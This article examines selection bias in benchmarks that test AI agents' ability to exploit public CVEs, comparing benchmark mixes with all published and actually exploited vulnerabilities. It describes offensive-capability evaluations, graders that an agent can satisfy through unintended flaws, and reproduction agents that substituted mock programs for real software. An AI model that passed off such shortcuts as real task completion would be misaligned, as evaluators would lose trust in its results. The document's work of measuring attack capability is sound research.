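# Selection bias toward easy, well-documented CVEs in AI exploitation benchmarks

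## What is a CVE exploitation benchmark, and how can the choice of CVEs bias it?

A CVE exploitation benchmark tests whether an AI agent can attack software through publicly recorded vulnerabilities. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, which it uses to work through a task in many small steps. The benchmark's builders pick some known vulnerabilities, set up a working copy of each vulnerable program and let the agent attack the copies. The score is the percentage of copies the agent attacks successfully. Governments, AI developers and security researchers use these scores to judge how much an agent would help an attacker.

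Benchmark builders can only use vulnerabilities that they manage to reproduce. If those are unusually simple and well documented, the agent's success rate will overstate how well it can exploit other vulnerabilities.

### CVE records and bug classes

A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a numbered public record of one vulnerability in a specific product. Each record holds an identifier, a brief description and references to related reports and advisories, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and information about fixes. The organisations that assign the numbers also write the records, and under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* many of them are the suppliers of the affected software. The amount of detail in a record therefore often depends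 on the supplier.

A CVE's description usually gives little detail. CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerabilities & Exposures (CVE)*, a glossary entry for security trainees, describes the text as enough to identify the flaw but not enough to weaponize it. The details are in the patch, the supplier's advisory or a researcher's write-up. Some write-ups include a proof of concept (PoC), which is code or steps that show that the vulnerability can be triggered. A PoC may fall short of a full attack. For example, it may crash a program that a more skilled attacker could take over. A PoC or working attack for a CVE is called a public exploit if anyone can find it online.

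Most CVE records also label the type of weakness behind the flaw, or "bug class". The labels come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE. *CWE List Version 5.0* has 956 entries. A handful of bug classes appear repeatedly in these benchmarks.

In SQL injection (CWE-89), a program builds a database command partly from user input. MITRE's *CWE-89* explains that if the program does not neutralize that input properly, the database treats some of it as instructions. The attacker can then read or change data. Path traversal (CWE-22) is the equivalent mistake with file names. The attacker supplies a path that leads out of the folder the program is supposed to stay in. In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a website puts one user's input into pages for other users without cleaning it, so the attacker's script runs in their browsers.

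In unauthenticated remote code execution, an attacker with no account on a system runs commands of their choosing on it over the network. This is an outcome that several bug classes can lead to. Memory corruption is a family of bug classes that includes writing beyond the end of a reserved block of memory (CWE-787) and using a block after the program has released it (CWE-416). It is often easy to crash a program this way, but taking control of it usually requires arranging the contents of memory precisely and getting around the operating system's defences. Memory corruption therefore tends to demand the most work of anything on this list.

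### What a severity score measures

FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10 and counts 9.0 or above as "critical". The base score, the number people normally quote, reflects a flaw's fixed characteristics and assumes a reasonable worst case for the damage, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*. It combines the damage with the ease of attack, which depends on whether the attacker can work over the network, needs an account, needs a victim to do something, or needs special conditions.

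Ease of attack strongly affects a flaw's score in CVSS version 3.1. A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone can attack it over the network, with no account, no action by a victim and no special conditions, and the attack causes total loss of secrecy, integrity and availability. The same flaw scores 8.8 if the attacker needs an ordinary user account or a victim has to click on something, and 8.1 if the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A flaw with any of these obstacles therefore cannot be rated critical unless its damage spreads beyond the component that contains it, which the formula treats separately. A benchmark that admits only critical flaws thus largely selects for low barriers to attack. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), whose *CVE-Bench* contains 40 critical web vulnerabilities, write that the rating indicates "high exploitability".

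The severity score doesn't measure how much work it takes to write an exploit, so two bugs with the same critical score can differ greatly in difficulty. Two of the flaws in CVE-Bench score 9.8. One, CVE-2024-4223, is a missing permission check in a WordPress plugin, and exploiting it takes little more than sending a request that the plugin should have refused. The other, CVE-2024-4323, is a memory corruption flaw in Fluent Bit, a program that collects log files. Using it to gain control of a machine would take serious engineering, although the reference attack in CVE-Bench only makes the service stop responding.

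The base score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the score measures severity rather than risk, and that nobody should use it alone. Only separate, optional metrics account for whether a public exploit exists.

### One task from start to finish

One example task uses the WordPress flaw, which is in Tutor LMS, a plugin for running online courses. In versions up to 2.7.0, several of the plugin's functions fail to check whether the person calling them has permission. Zhu and colleagues run a vulnerable version in containers, which are packaged, isolated software environments that share the host's operating-system kernel, the core of the system. One container holds the website and another its database. The researchers also wrote a working attack to confirm that the flaw survives in the rebuilt copy. A CVE that passes this check is called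 reproducible. Setting up the software and reproducing the attack typically took them between 5 and 24 person-hours per vulnerability.

The agent receives the site's web address, a list of eight acceptable goals and some prohibitions. The goals include making the site unresponsive, altering the database, creating a file where ordinary users cannot, and logging in as the administrator. The agent may not guess passwords by brute force or attack the grading program. It sends requests, reads the responses and decides what to try next, for up to 30 rounds in the published experiments. The grader then checks for each of the eight goals, for example by testing whether the front page still loads, whether the table of posts has changed and when the administrator last logged in. The agent succeeds if it reaches any one goal.

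Because this grader checks only the outcome, the agent doesn't have to exploit the CVE that the task is named after. In one payroll system, the CVE described an SQL injection in a particular page. The agent AutoGPT instead got in through a different SQL injection in the login form, which Zhu and colleagues judged easier to find and exploit. Over five attempts, AutoGPT did better without the vulnerability description than with it, which the researchers attribute to its finding easier flaws when it wasn't directed to a specific one. A task can therefore be easier than exploiting its listed CVE, but no harder.

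*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, uses a stricter check. Its 40 vulnerabilities come from bug bounty programmes, in which software projects pay outsiders who report flaws. In the exploitation tasks, an attack counts only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version of the program and fails against the patched one. One target, the developer platform Lunary, let a user delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it. The patch adds that check, so the agent's attack must fail once the patch is applied. An attack through an unrelated flaw would normally work on both versions, so it would not count.

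How much the agent knows at the start matters a great deal. In the one-day setting, it gets a description of the known vulnerability, which in CVE-Bench is the text from the NVD. In the zero-day setting, it gets the target but no description of the flaw. The term "zero-day" is a little misleading here, because the flaw is old and public, and the model may have read about it in training. Greig (2026) explains in *Google*, a news report on Google's vulnerability research, that a zero-day outside benchmarks is a flaw that attackers exploit before the supplier knows of it.

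Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Zhu and colleagues report results for one attempt and for five, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt at every task would solve about 10% of tasks with one attempt and 41% with five. An agent that always solved the same 10% of tasks and no others would score 10% in both cases. A five-attempt score from one benchmark is therefore not comparable with a one-attempt score from another, and no standard correction will convert one into the other.

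### Which vulnerabilities is the score about?

A score of 60% on forty vulnerabilities measures performance on those forty, but people who quote it usually want to draw conclusions about a larger set, called the target population. Selection bias is the error that arises because the vulnerabilities tested differ systematically from the target population. Testing four hundred vulnerabilities chosen in the same way would make the score more precise but would not remove this error.

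There are at least three candidates for the population, and they are very different.

The most obvious population for a benchmark to represent is all published CVEs. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Google's researchers, quoted by Greig, add that AI is also changing the types of vulnerability people find. A test set drawn from the CVEs of 2024 may therefore represent that year quite well but 2026 rather badly.

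Another candidate is the set of CVEs that attackers have used in real attacks, which VulnCheck estimates at about 1.4% of the total. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists such CVEs in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the catalogue rose only 37%. Of the 975 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's September 2026 release, attackers had exploited three.

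Counts of exploited vulnerabilities are uncertain and vary, since nobody sees every attack and the counting rules differ. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that pools several catalogues and dates each vulnerability by its first listing, shows 674 for eight months of the same year. It also cautions against dividing such listings by the number of published CVEs, because that number has grown partly as more parties have been allowed to issue CVE records.

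Exploited CVEs are also a different mixture of bugs. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks bug classes and gives the number of CVEs in each that appear in the KEV catalogue. Cross-site scripting ranks first, with 7. Injection of operating-system commands ranks only ninth, but has 20. Missing authorization, the kind of mistake in the Tutor LMS plugin, ranks fourth and has none. (The ranking combines how common a class is with how severe its bugs are, so it is not a pure count of frequency.)

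The last candidate is the hardest bugs that a capable attacker could use. No catalogue of these bugs exists, and compiling one would take expert judgement. Yet this population matters most for judging whether a new model would let attackers do things they previously couldn't. An average success rate is a poor summary here, because one reliable attack on a well-defended target may be more informative than thirty on neglected web plugins.

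The right population depends on the decision the benchmark is meant to inform. A company with a backlog of patches should care mostly about the CVEs that attackers use. The set of all published CVEs is the easiest to sample from but arguably the least interesting, since most of them are never used in an attack. A benchmark can be badly skewed as a sample of one population and tolerable as a sample of another, so anyone who calls it biased needs to specify the population.

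### An easy mix, and easy bugs with published answers

Two things can go wrong with a benchmark of simple, well-documented CVEs, and they call for different remedies.

A benchmark may contain a larger share of easy bugs than the population it is meant to represent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones. It would score 68% on a benchmark in which 80% of the bugs are easy, but its true rate would be 38% in a population where only 30% are easy. The gap comes entirely from the different proportions of easy and hard bugs. Reweighting can correct the score if the real proportions are known and the benchmark has enough hard bugs to measure the 20% rate properly, but not if it has no hard bugs at all.

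The 80% is also hard to interpret. Suppose that every easy bug in the benchmark has a public exploit, and that the model read those exploits in training. An agent that succeeded through skill should do about as well on a new easy bug that nobody has written up, but one that depended on exploit details seen in training, which is called recall or memorization, might do far worse. Easiness and publication go together in this test set, so the result cannot be credited to either, a problem statisticians call confounding. Reweighting does not fix this, because it would still be unclear what the 80% measures.

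The agent may also find the exploit details by searching during the test, which is called retrieval. Builders can prevent this by cutting off internet access. Recall is harder to exclude. The usual safeguard is to test on CVEs published after the model's training cutoff, which is the developer's stated end date for the training data.

Either problem can occur without the other. If a benchmark contained only difficult memory corruption bugs, but researchers had published detailed exploits for all of them, a model could still score well by recalling those exploits. A model trained last year could recall little about trivial web bugs disclosed last week, but its score on them would still be very weak evidence of how well it can exploit hard targets.

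## How does a CVE get into a benchmark, and which ones drop out?

Most CVEs never become benchmark tasks, because someone has to rebuild the vulnerable program and show that an attack on it works. Builders need to obtain a vulnerable version that still builds, a machine that can run it, and a report detailed enough to show how to trigger the flaw. The flaw must also trigger reliably, and a program must be able to check whether an attack succeeded. A CVE can drop out by failing any of these requirements, but simple web flaws tend to meet them all.

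### Getting the old software to run

Benchmark builders need the exact vulnerable version of a program, and they usually get it by choosing open-source software, which anyone can download and pass on. This leaves out most commercial products, such as office suites and corporate firewalls, and cloud services that run only on the supplier's machines. Zhu and colleagues include only free, open-source applications in CVE-Bench. The benchmark in *AgentXploit* (2026), with 72 flaws from 12 projects, similarly requires targets to run without proprietary infrastructure.

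Open-source web applications are plentiful. Eleven of the 40 CVEs in CVE-Bench are in WordPress or its plugins. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically turns CVE records into test tasks. PHP, the language of WordPress plugins, is also the most common language among the candidates collected for that system.

Benchmark builders may exclude even open-source software if it is too large. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, found 744 candidate web flaws, then discarded those in projects with repositories larger than 30 MB to keep the experiments manageable. The size limit removed 70% of the candidates, presumably including many in the more complicated applications. They kept 80 of the remaining 224.

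The program must then run in a container, usually on Linux. Containers share the host's kernel, so a Linux container can't run Windows-only software or reproduce a kernel flaw. Software for routers and phones may need special hardware or an emulator. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TAILOR, an automated rebuilding system that cannot cover Windows-only flaws and has no support for hardware, mobile or smart-device flaws.

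Virtual machines have their own kernels, which removes part of this obstacle. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) used them to build an archive of 56 reproduced CVEs. Even so, 49 of these are in applications without a graphical interface, three in the kernel and one in a graphical application. Builders can also test firmware, the software inside devices, if they set out to do so. *ReproBench* (2026) uses 30 firmware CVEs chosen from 696. A typical web application needs no such effort because it runs on a Linux server without a screen and the agent reaches it over the network.

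Old versions of software are often hard to build because libraries change and download sites close. In TAILOR's trial on 200 CVEs, 88 attempts failed, 52 of them while the system was building the environment. When Nguyen and colleagues tried vultest, an older tool, they couldn't reproduce most of its vulnerabilities because the system images it relied on were no longer accessible.

Small web applications have an advantage here because their layout is standard. In CVE-Factory, tasks with two containers had a success rate 6% higher than tasks with one. Luo and colleagues explain that 83% of the two-container tasks pair an application with a database, while the single-container tasks often involve low-level flaws, such as memory corruption, that are hard to set up. Complicated web systems lose the advantage, since tasks with three or four containers had a success rate 10% below the single-container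 rate.

WordPress may be the easiest case because a builder can keep the same base system and swap the plugin. According to Nguyen and colleagues, one tool automatically generated 484 vulnerable WordPress set-ups, but it did not test whether they were exploitable.

### What vulnerability reports leave out

Someone with a running copy of the vulnerable software must still trigger the flaw, and CVE records seldom explain how. The most detailed evidence on this comes from a 2018 paper, *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*. Mu, Cuevas and colleagues tried to reproduce 368 memory-error vulnerabilities in Linux software, 291 of which had CVE numbers. They sampled these vulnerabilities from 17 years of reports.

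Five experienced analysts first worked only from the reports and the pages they linked to, and used fixed default settings for any missing details. If a report named no operating system, for example, they used a Linux release from about the year of the report. They counted a vulnerability as reproduced if the program crashed. After about 1,600 hours, they had reproduced 202 of the 368 vulnerabilities, or 54.9%. They then retried the failures by debugging, reading source code and borrowing details from reports of similar flaws. After another 2,000 hours, they had reproduced 95.9%, and there were only 15 vulnerabilities that none of them could reproduce.

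Later papers sometimes misreport this result. Nguyen et al. give 54.9% as the result of the full 3,600 hours, but that result was 95.9%. He et al. credit the work to 43 analysts, but 43 is the number of security professionals who answered an accompanying survey.

Almost every report lacked some information, but some gaps mattered much more than others. The table shows how often each piece of information was missing, as a share of first-round successes and as a share of first-round failures.

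| Missing information | 202 successes | 166 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Installation instructions | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| Software configuration | 94.1% | 80.1% |
| How to verify the result | 22.3% | 52.4% |
| Operating system | 17.3% | 29.5% |
| How to use the PoC | 6.9% | 50.0% |
| The PoC itself | 0% | 25.9% |

Analysts could usually guess how to install a program but had much more trouble guessing how to attack it. The last row partly reflects the rules, because Mu and colleagues counted any report without a PoC as a first-round failure. Even having a PoC wasn't always enough, because the analysts had to correct errors in 33 of the PoCs.

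The study included only memory errors, so it can't show whether reports of web flaws are more complete. Those reports may be easier to follow, though, because a web attack often consists of a few requests to a server, which a report can give in full. A memory error, by contrast, may appear only with particular compiler options or library versions.

The study also suggests that attempts to reproduce a CVE often fail for lack of time. The second round took about 13 hours for each additional success. A benchmark team that gives up on each CVE after a day's work will lose many that a more patient team could have kept, mainly poorly documented ones.

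More recent evidence also weakly suggests that better-documented CVEs are reproduced more often. TAILOR reproduced 64.5% of the 76 CVEs for which the NVD linked to a PoC and 53.1% of the 98 without such a link, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Triggering the flaw reliably and grading the attack

Attacks on some flaws succeed only some of the time. Exploiting a race condition depends on two operations happening in the right order, and many memory corruption attacks depend on how the program happens to arrange its memory. These flaws make poor test items because a failed attempt could be due to the agent or to bad luck.

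Web flaws tend to behave more consistently, because a fresh copy of a website with the same database will usually answer the same request in the same way. But of 112 web CVEs for which He and colleagues had records of the attack, 93 required the application to be in a particular state first, such as having a certain user account. When they replayed 51 claimed successes, they saw the effect again in only 36.

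Finally, a program has to be able to detect a successful attack. Many web attacks leave an obvious trace, such as a new file or a changed database table. Luo and colleagues attribute CVE-Factory's 69.5% success rate for cross-site scripting to tests that only have to inspect the server's response. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark built on the large engines that run other programs' code, describes web exploitation as "essentially a single-step outcome", which an agent either reaches or doesn't. But attacks on those engines go through several stages.

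Grading web attacks can still go wrong. Daniel Kang, presenting CVE-Bench for Zhu and colleagues, gave the example of security testers who prove they control a database by making it pause with a "sleep" command. A grader that searched the database logs for that word would also give credit for a login attempt by a user named "sleep". According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 of CVE-Bench fixed validity problems in the original evaluation, and version 2.1 replaced arbitrary file upload with remote code execution as a sign of success.

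Automatic grading also limits which attacks count. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader recognises only eight standard attacks, so an agent that did some other kind of damage would score nothing.

Memory flaws don't always fail more often than web flaws. In CVE-Factory, a broad class of memory-safety flaws had a success rate above 75%, higher than that of cross-site scripting. However, CVE-Factory's tests only have to detect the flaw before a fix and its absence afterwards, so a test may only need to cause a crash, not take control of the machine.

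### How CVE-Bench arrived at 40 CVEs

CVE-Bench combines most of these filters. Zhu and colleagues started with critical-rated CVEs published from 1 May to 14 June 2024. They kept those in free, open-source web applications, then removed any that depend on a particular platform, such as Windows, and any they couldn't reproduce. They reproduced each attack from the published PoC if there was one, and otherwise from the description and any patch. Forty CVEs remained, which at 5 to 24 person-hours each amounts to 200 to 960 person-hours of work.

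The paper does not report how many CVEs the team started with or how many each rule removed. The only figure comes from Kang, who said in the talk that the team dropped "about half" at the reproduction stage. If the 40 CVEs are what remained, roughly 80 reached that stage. The team probably removed more CVEs earlier, when it excluded closed-source software, non-web software and flaws rated below critical.

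Kang reported that some CVEs were lost during reproduction because they required resources that the general public can't get, and others because the vulnerable version was no longer accessible. Neither reason concerns the difficulty of the attack, so the lost CVEs may have been no harder to exploit than the 40 that remained, although they probably came from less accessible software. If the benchmark skews easy, the restriction to critical web flaws is a more likely cause.

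### Does a fixed date window avoid sampling bias?

Kang said the team collected CVEs from a specific date range "to avoid any issues with sampling bias", a concern that came from the laboratory's own experience. In the zero-day setting, an earlier agent had exploited up to 60% of 15 vulnerabilities the laboratory had chosen. The success rate on CVE-Bench in the same setting was about 10%.

The fixed date window does leave much less room for bias in choosing individual CVEs. People who pick CVEs one by one may favour famous ones, or ones they expect an agent to handle. AutoPenBench, for instance, includes 11 "iconic" CVEs such as Log4Shell and Heartbleed, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing.

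The date window doesn't change the later selection rules. A critical flaw in a closed-source product was ineligible whether its CVE came out in May 2024 or in any other month. CVE-Bench may be a fair sample of reproducible, critical flaws in open-source web applications, but the window can't make it representative of critical CVEs in general, let alone of the flaws that attackers use.

Six weeks is also a short period, and CVE records tend to appear in batches. Nineteen of the 40 came out on 14 May, 17 May or 6 June. Of the seven from 6 June, five are in AI applications, including three in one program, LoLLMs. Four of the five from 17 May are in WordPress or its plugins, and two of these have CVE numbers from 2023, so the ages of the flaws vary more than the window suggests. A test set with such clusters carries less information than 40 independent draws would, and a window a month later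 might have produced a noticeably different mix.

### What automated pipelines changed

AI agents can now do much of the rebuilding with far less time and money. CVE-Factory takes 48 minutes per CVE on average. TAILOR costs $2.79 on average, and Nguyen and colleagues spent $0.73 per CVE with a cheaper model. Builders can therefore attempt hundreds of CVEs and keep adding new ones. Luo and colleagues, for example, continuously update their benchmark of 190 tasks.

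The pipelines still filter CVEs, often before rebuilding starts. Luo and colleagues give each CVE a score that goes up if it has a public PoC, exploit link or patch and goes down if it needs particular hardware or proprietary software. Their screening left 554 candidates from May to December 2025, and December alone had 7,152 new CVE records. Nguyen and colleagues took 795 CVEs from the data set of CVE-GENIE, an earlier pipeline, and kept the 442 that affect Linux and have a public PoC. They tried to rebuild a random sample of 110 and succeeded with 60, so their 55% success rate applies only to Linux flaws with a public PoC. Any test set built this way will favour well-documented CVEs, even if rebuilding becomes cheaper.

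Limits on time and money cause further losses. In the same experiment, 34 of the 110 attempts hit a 90-minute limit. Some of those CVEs might have been reproduced with more time. Mu and colleagues reproduced most of the CVEs they had first failed on by spending another 2,000 hours.

TAILOR's results are only weak evidence that web flaws are easier to rebuild. It succeeded on 59.2% of web CVEs and 44.2% of the others, but the two groups weren't comparable. CVEs from a set that CVE-GENIE had mostly failed to reproduce made up 72% of the non-web cases and 37% of the web cases, and that imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 6 percentage points. TAILOR could also spend up to $10 on each web CVE but only $6 on each of the others. The sample was small too, with just 43 non-web cases.

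Automating benchmark construction has added a new way for hard CVEs to drop out. CVE-Factory reported success on 499 of its 554 candidates, but Luo and colleagues rejected 187 of these after manual checks, leaving 312, or 56% of the total. (Their headline rate of 66.2% excludes CVEs they judged impossible to reproduce.) In 94 of the rejected cases, the agents had built a mock version of the program. For 42 of those, the real software was inaccessible, for example because its owner had deleted the repository. In others, the agents had decided the real program was too complex. Without the manual checks, some complicated CVEs would have entered the benchmark as simple ones.

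*FORGE* (2026) uses agents to write a minimal application around the real vulnerable package, a deliberate simplification that avoids many set-up failures. The flaw is genuine, but an attacker no longer has to reach it through the larger program that would normally surround it.

### Ready-made collections

Builders can avoid most of this work by taking targets from an existing collection. One well-known collection is Vulhub, an open-source set of vulnerable environments for security education that run in Docker containers. Under its contributor guide, a vulnerability must have a high severity score or be widely exploited in real attacks. The affected software must be open source and run in a Linux container, which excludes Windows-only programs and proprietary firmware. The exploit must be "reliable and deterministic".

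Vulhub also requires every entry to include instructions for reproducing the flaw and proof that the attack succeeded. Every CVE in a benchmark made from these environments would therefore have a public walkthrough, written for the same set-up that the agent faces. Vulhub's rules, unlike CVE-Bench's, give weight to use in real attacks. If a benchmark is meant to represent the CVEs that attackers favour, Vulhub may be the more relevant sample despite the public walkthroughs.

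Entries can also drop out later. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Vulhub depends on volunteers to maintain its build files and on other sites to keep hosting the underlying images and downloads. If either stops, old environments may no longer build.

Some large collections go beyond web flaws. ARVO has more than 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source programs with large numbers of unusual inputs. Each comes with a patch and the input that triggers the flaw, according to *ExploitBench*. Many are memory errors, so large numbers of such flaws can pass the filters if someone saves the triggering input when the flaw is found. But that input usually only crashes the program, which falls well short of a full attack.

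## Are web bugs really over-represented, and compared with what?

Web bugs make up most of the best-known CVE benchmarks, but they are also very common among CVEs in general. The share of web software in the benchmarks is at most about three times its share of all published CVEs. The benchmarks differ in another way from the vulnerabilities that attackers use, because they almost entirely leave out firewalls, routers and operating systems, which attackers often target.

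"Web bug" can mean a bug class that occurs almost only on websites, such as cross-site scripting, or any flaw in a web application. CVE statistics usually count bug classes, while benchmark papers often count types of application, so the two counts can differ a lot. For example, a missing permission check in a WordPress plugin is a web bug only under the second definition, because the same bug class also occurs in other software.

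### What two benchmarks contain

CVE-Bench is limited to web applications by design. Zhu and colleagues sort its 40 flaws by application type.

| Application type | Flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content management | 12 | WordPress plugins, SeaCMS |
| AI or machine learning | 7 | LoLLMs, Lobe Chat, Jan |
| Business management | 6 | Dolibarr, SuiteCRM |
| Operational monitoring | 4 | Cacti, Zabbix, Fluent Bit |
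| Web infrastructure | 3 | Spin, Genie |
| Library or package | 3 | llama-cpp-python, D-Tale |
| E-commerce | 2 | PrestaShop |
| Server management, mail server, web portal | 1 each | Froxlor, Stalwart, Lylme Spage |

The label "web application" is loose, since the list includes the log collector Fluent Bit and a library for e-book files. But the list has no firewall, VPN gateway, browser or operating system.

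The reference attacks give a rough idea of the bug classes. Nine read data from a database, the usual result of SQL injection. Another nine create a file on the server, seven make the service stop responding, and six raise a user's privileges. The Fluent Bit flaw appears to be the only memory corruption bug among the 40.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) used a smaller set of 15 flaws, 14 from CVE records and one, ACIDRain, from an academic paper. They left out closed-source software and any CVE they couldn't reproduce, for example because its container was broken or its description was too vague. Two of the 15 are cross-site request forgeries (CWE-352), in which an attacker's page makes a logged-in user's browser send an unintended request.

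| Type of flaw | Software | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | WordPress plugins (two flaws), Travel Journal, Iris, Gnuboard | 6.1, 6.1, 6.1, 4.6, unrated |
| Cross-site request forgery | LedgerSMB, the target of CVE-2024-24524 | 7.5, 8.8 |
| SQL injection | WordPress plugin | 9.8 |
| Other routes to code execution | Astropy, HertzBeat, Symfony 1, Peering Manager | 8.4, 9.8, 5.0, 8.1 |
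| Leaked key | alf.io | 8.8 |
| Escape from a container | runc | 8.6 |
| Concurrency attack on a database | WooCommerce (ACIDRain) | unrated |

None of these is a memory corruption flaw. Thirteen are in web software. The exceptions are in runc, a tool that runs containers, and Astropy, a library for astronomers. The set does cover a wider range of severity than CVE-Bench, with only two flaws rated critical. The two WordPress scripting flaws share one CVE number, so the set is slightly smaller than it looks.

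### All published CVEs

Web bug classes are prominent in the CVE list too. Helme (2026), in *XSS ranked #1 top threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA*, counted 7,303 cross-site scripting flaws among the 43,473 CVEs in 2025, or about 17%. SQL injection accounted for another 3,758, or 9%. Adding cross-site request forgery and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them, brings the share to 30%.

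The full share of web software among CVEs must be higher, because permission errors and path traversal are also common in web applications. CVE-Bench, which is 100% web software, therefore has at most about three times the share found among CVEs generally. Fang and colleagues' set has five cross-site scripting flaws, compared with the two or three expected from the 2025 proportions, and an excess that small could be due to chance.

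Many CVEs come from WordPress and its plugins. Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress plugin security, assigned about 15% of the CVEs published in 2025 (7,007), according to an analysis by Cisco's Jerry Gamblin, reported in The Stack. WordPress and its plugins make up 28% of CVE-Bench, so they are over-represented by a factor of less than two. But the individual products with the most CVEs that year were the Linux kernel, Windows 10 and Android, in that order, and CVE-Bench includes none of them.

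Bug-class figures for other years are less reliable. MITRE (2024) warned that its counts for most classes were low, possibly because NVD analysts had not classified many records from the first half of 2024. Labelling has since improved. The organisation that published the CVE supplied a bug class for 67% of records, up from 53% a year earlier (MITRE, *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*, 2025). Cross-site scripting CVEs rose by more than 3,000 between the two lists, but some of the increase may just reflect better labelling.

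Cross-site scripting may make up a smaller share of CVEs in 2026 than in 2025. According to SQ Magazine (2026), it accounted for 599 of the 6,153 CVEs that the NVD published from 1 April to 2 May, or 9.7%, and was still the most common class. If the lower share held for the whole year, a test set full of scripting flaws would resemble the CVEs of 2026 less than those of 2025. However, one month is weak evidence, and some of the newest records may not have had a class yet.

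### The CVEs that attackers use

CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has a very different mix of bug classes. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) covers the 182 CVE records in the catalogue from June 2024 to June 2025. The table compares their bug classes with Helme's counts for 2025. The periods only partly overlap, but many of the differences are too large for that to matter much.

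| Bug class | All CVEs, 2025 | CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| SQL injection | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| Missing authorization | 5.0% | 0% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3.9% | 0% |
| Path traversal | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Injection of operating-system commands | 1.7% | 11.0% |
| Use after free | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 1.2% | 6.6% |
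| Missing authentication | 0.8% | 6.0% |

(Deserialization flaws arise when a program rebuilds stored objects from data that an attacker can alter, which may let the attacker run code.)

Cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery together make up 29% of all CVEs but only 6% of the exploited ones. Six classes of memory error, including use after free and out-of-bounds write, account for roughly 9% of all CVEs but 21% of the exploited ones.

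MITRE suggests several reasons for such differences. Code-scanning tools find some bug classes easily, which may inflate the number of those bugs in the CVE list. Attackers may prefer flaws that are easy to exploit or that let them run code. Defenders also detect some attacks more easily than others. Forged requests, for instance, are harder to detect because they look like valid ones and part of the attack happens outside the victim's network. The zeros in the table therefore don't show that attackers never use those classes.

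The low figures for scripting and SQL injection don't mean that attackers avoid the web. Firewalls and routers usually have a web page for administrators, and a missing authentication check or command injection in that page can give an attacker control of the device. An agent that is good at attacking web applications already has some of the skills needed to attack these devices. But their software is usually proprietary, so a benchmark that requires open-source targets will exclude it.

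CISA's catalogue lists vendors and products but not product types, so the best figures by type come from VulnCheck, which keeps a larger catalogue. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, while CISA added 245. The most frequent targets were network edge devices, such as firewalls, VPNs and proxies. VulnCheck's *Exploring Network Edge Devices* (2026) attributes 181 of the 884 vulnerabilities (20%) to these devices. They also made up 191 of the 672 affected products, according to CyberScoop. Operating systems ranked fifth, after content management systems, open-source software and server software, but Garrity gives no count for them.

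In a summary of the edge-device study, Garrity (2026) writes that 23.7% of the exploited edge-device flaws appear in CISA's own catalogue, which would be about 43. If CISA added nearly all of those in 2025, edge devices made up roughly a sixth of its additions that year. The share could be higher, because CISA may also have added edge-device flaws that VulnCheck had logged in earlier years.

The mix of exploited vulnerabilities changed in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities and attributes a third of them to content management systems, mostly WordPress plugins. CVE-Bench has a similar share, with 12 content management flaws out of 40. AI software is over-represented in CVE-Bench by this measure, with 7 of the 40 flaws compared with 28 of VulnCheck's 495. But LoLLMs, which accounts for three of those seven, is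 on VulnCheck's list of exploited AI products.

Some of the WordPress share probably reflects who was looking for exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to security companies that began assigning many more CVE numbers to plugins. One of them, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation for 70 of the 495 vulnerabilities, compared with 19 for CISA. CISA's additions are mostly in products that are widespread in US federal agencies. VulnCheck's data is therefore better for judging whether an agent threatens small websites, and CISA's is better for judging the threat to government networks. CVE-Bench looks like a reasonable test of the threat to small websites but a poor one for government networks.

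### Does reproducing CVEs add to the skew?

Web software could dominate a test set because the eligibility rules favor it, or because other CVEs are harder to reproduce. Readers can seldom separate the two causes in a finished benchmark, because its builders rarely publish their failed attempts. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports its failures as well as its successes. Its automated pipeline, CVE-GENIE, tried 841 CVEs and reproduced 428 (51%).

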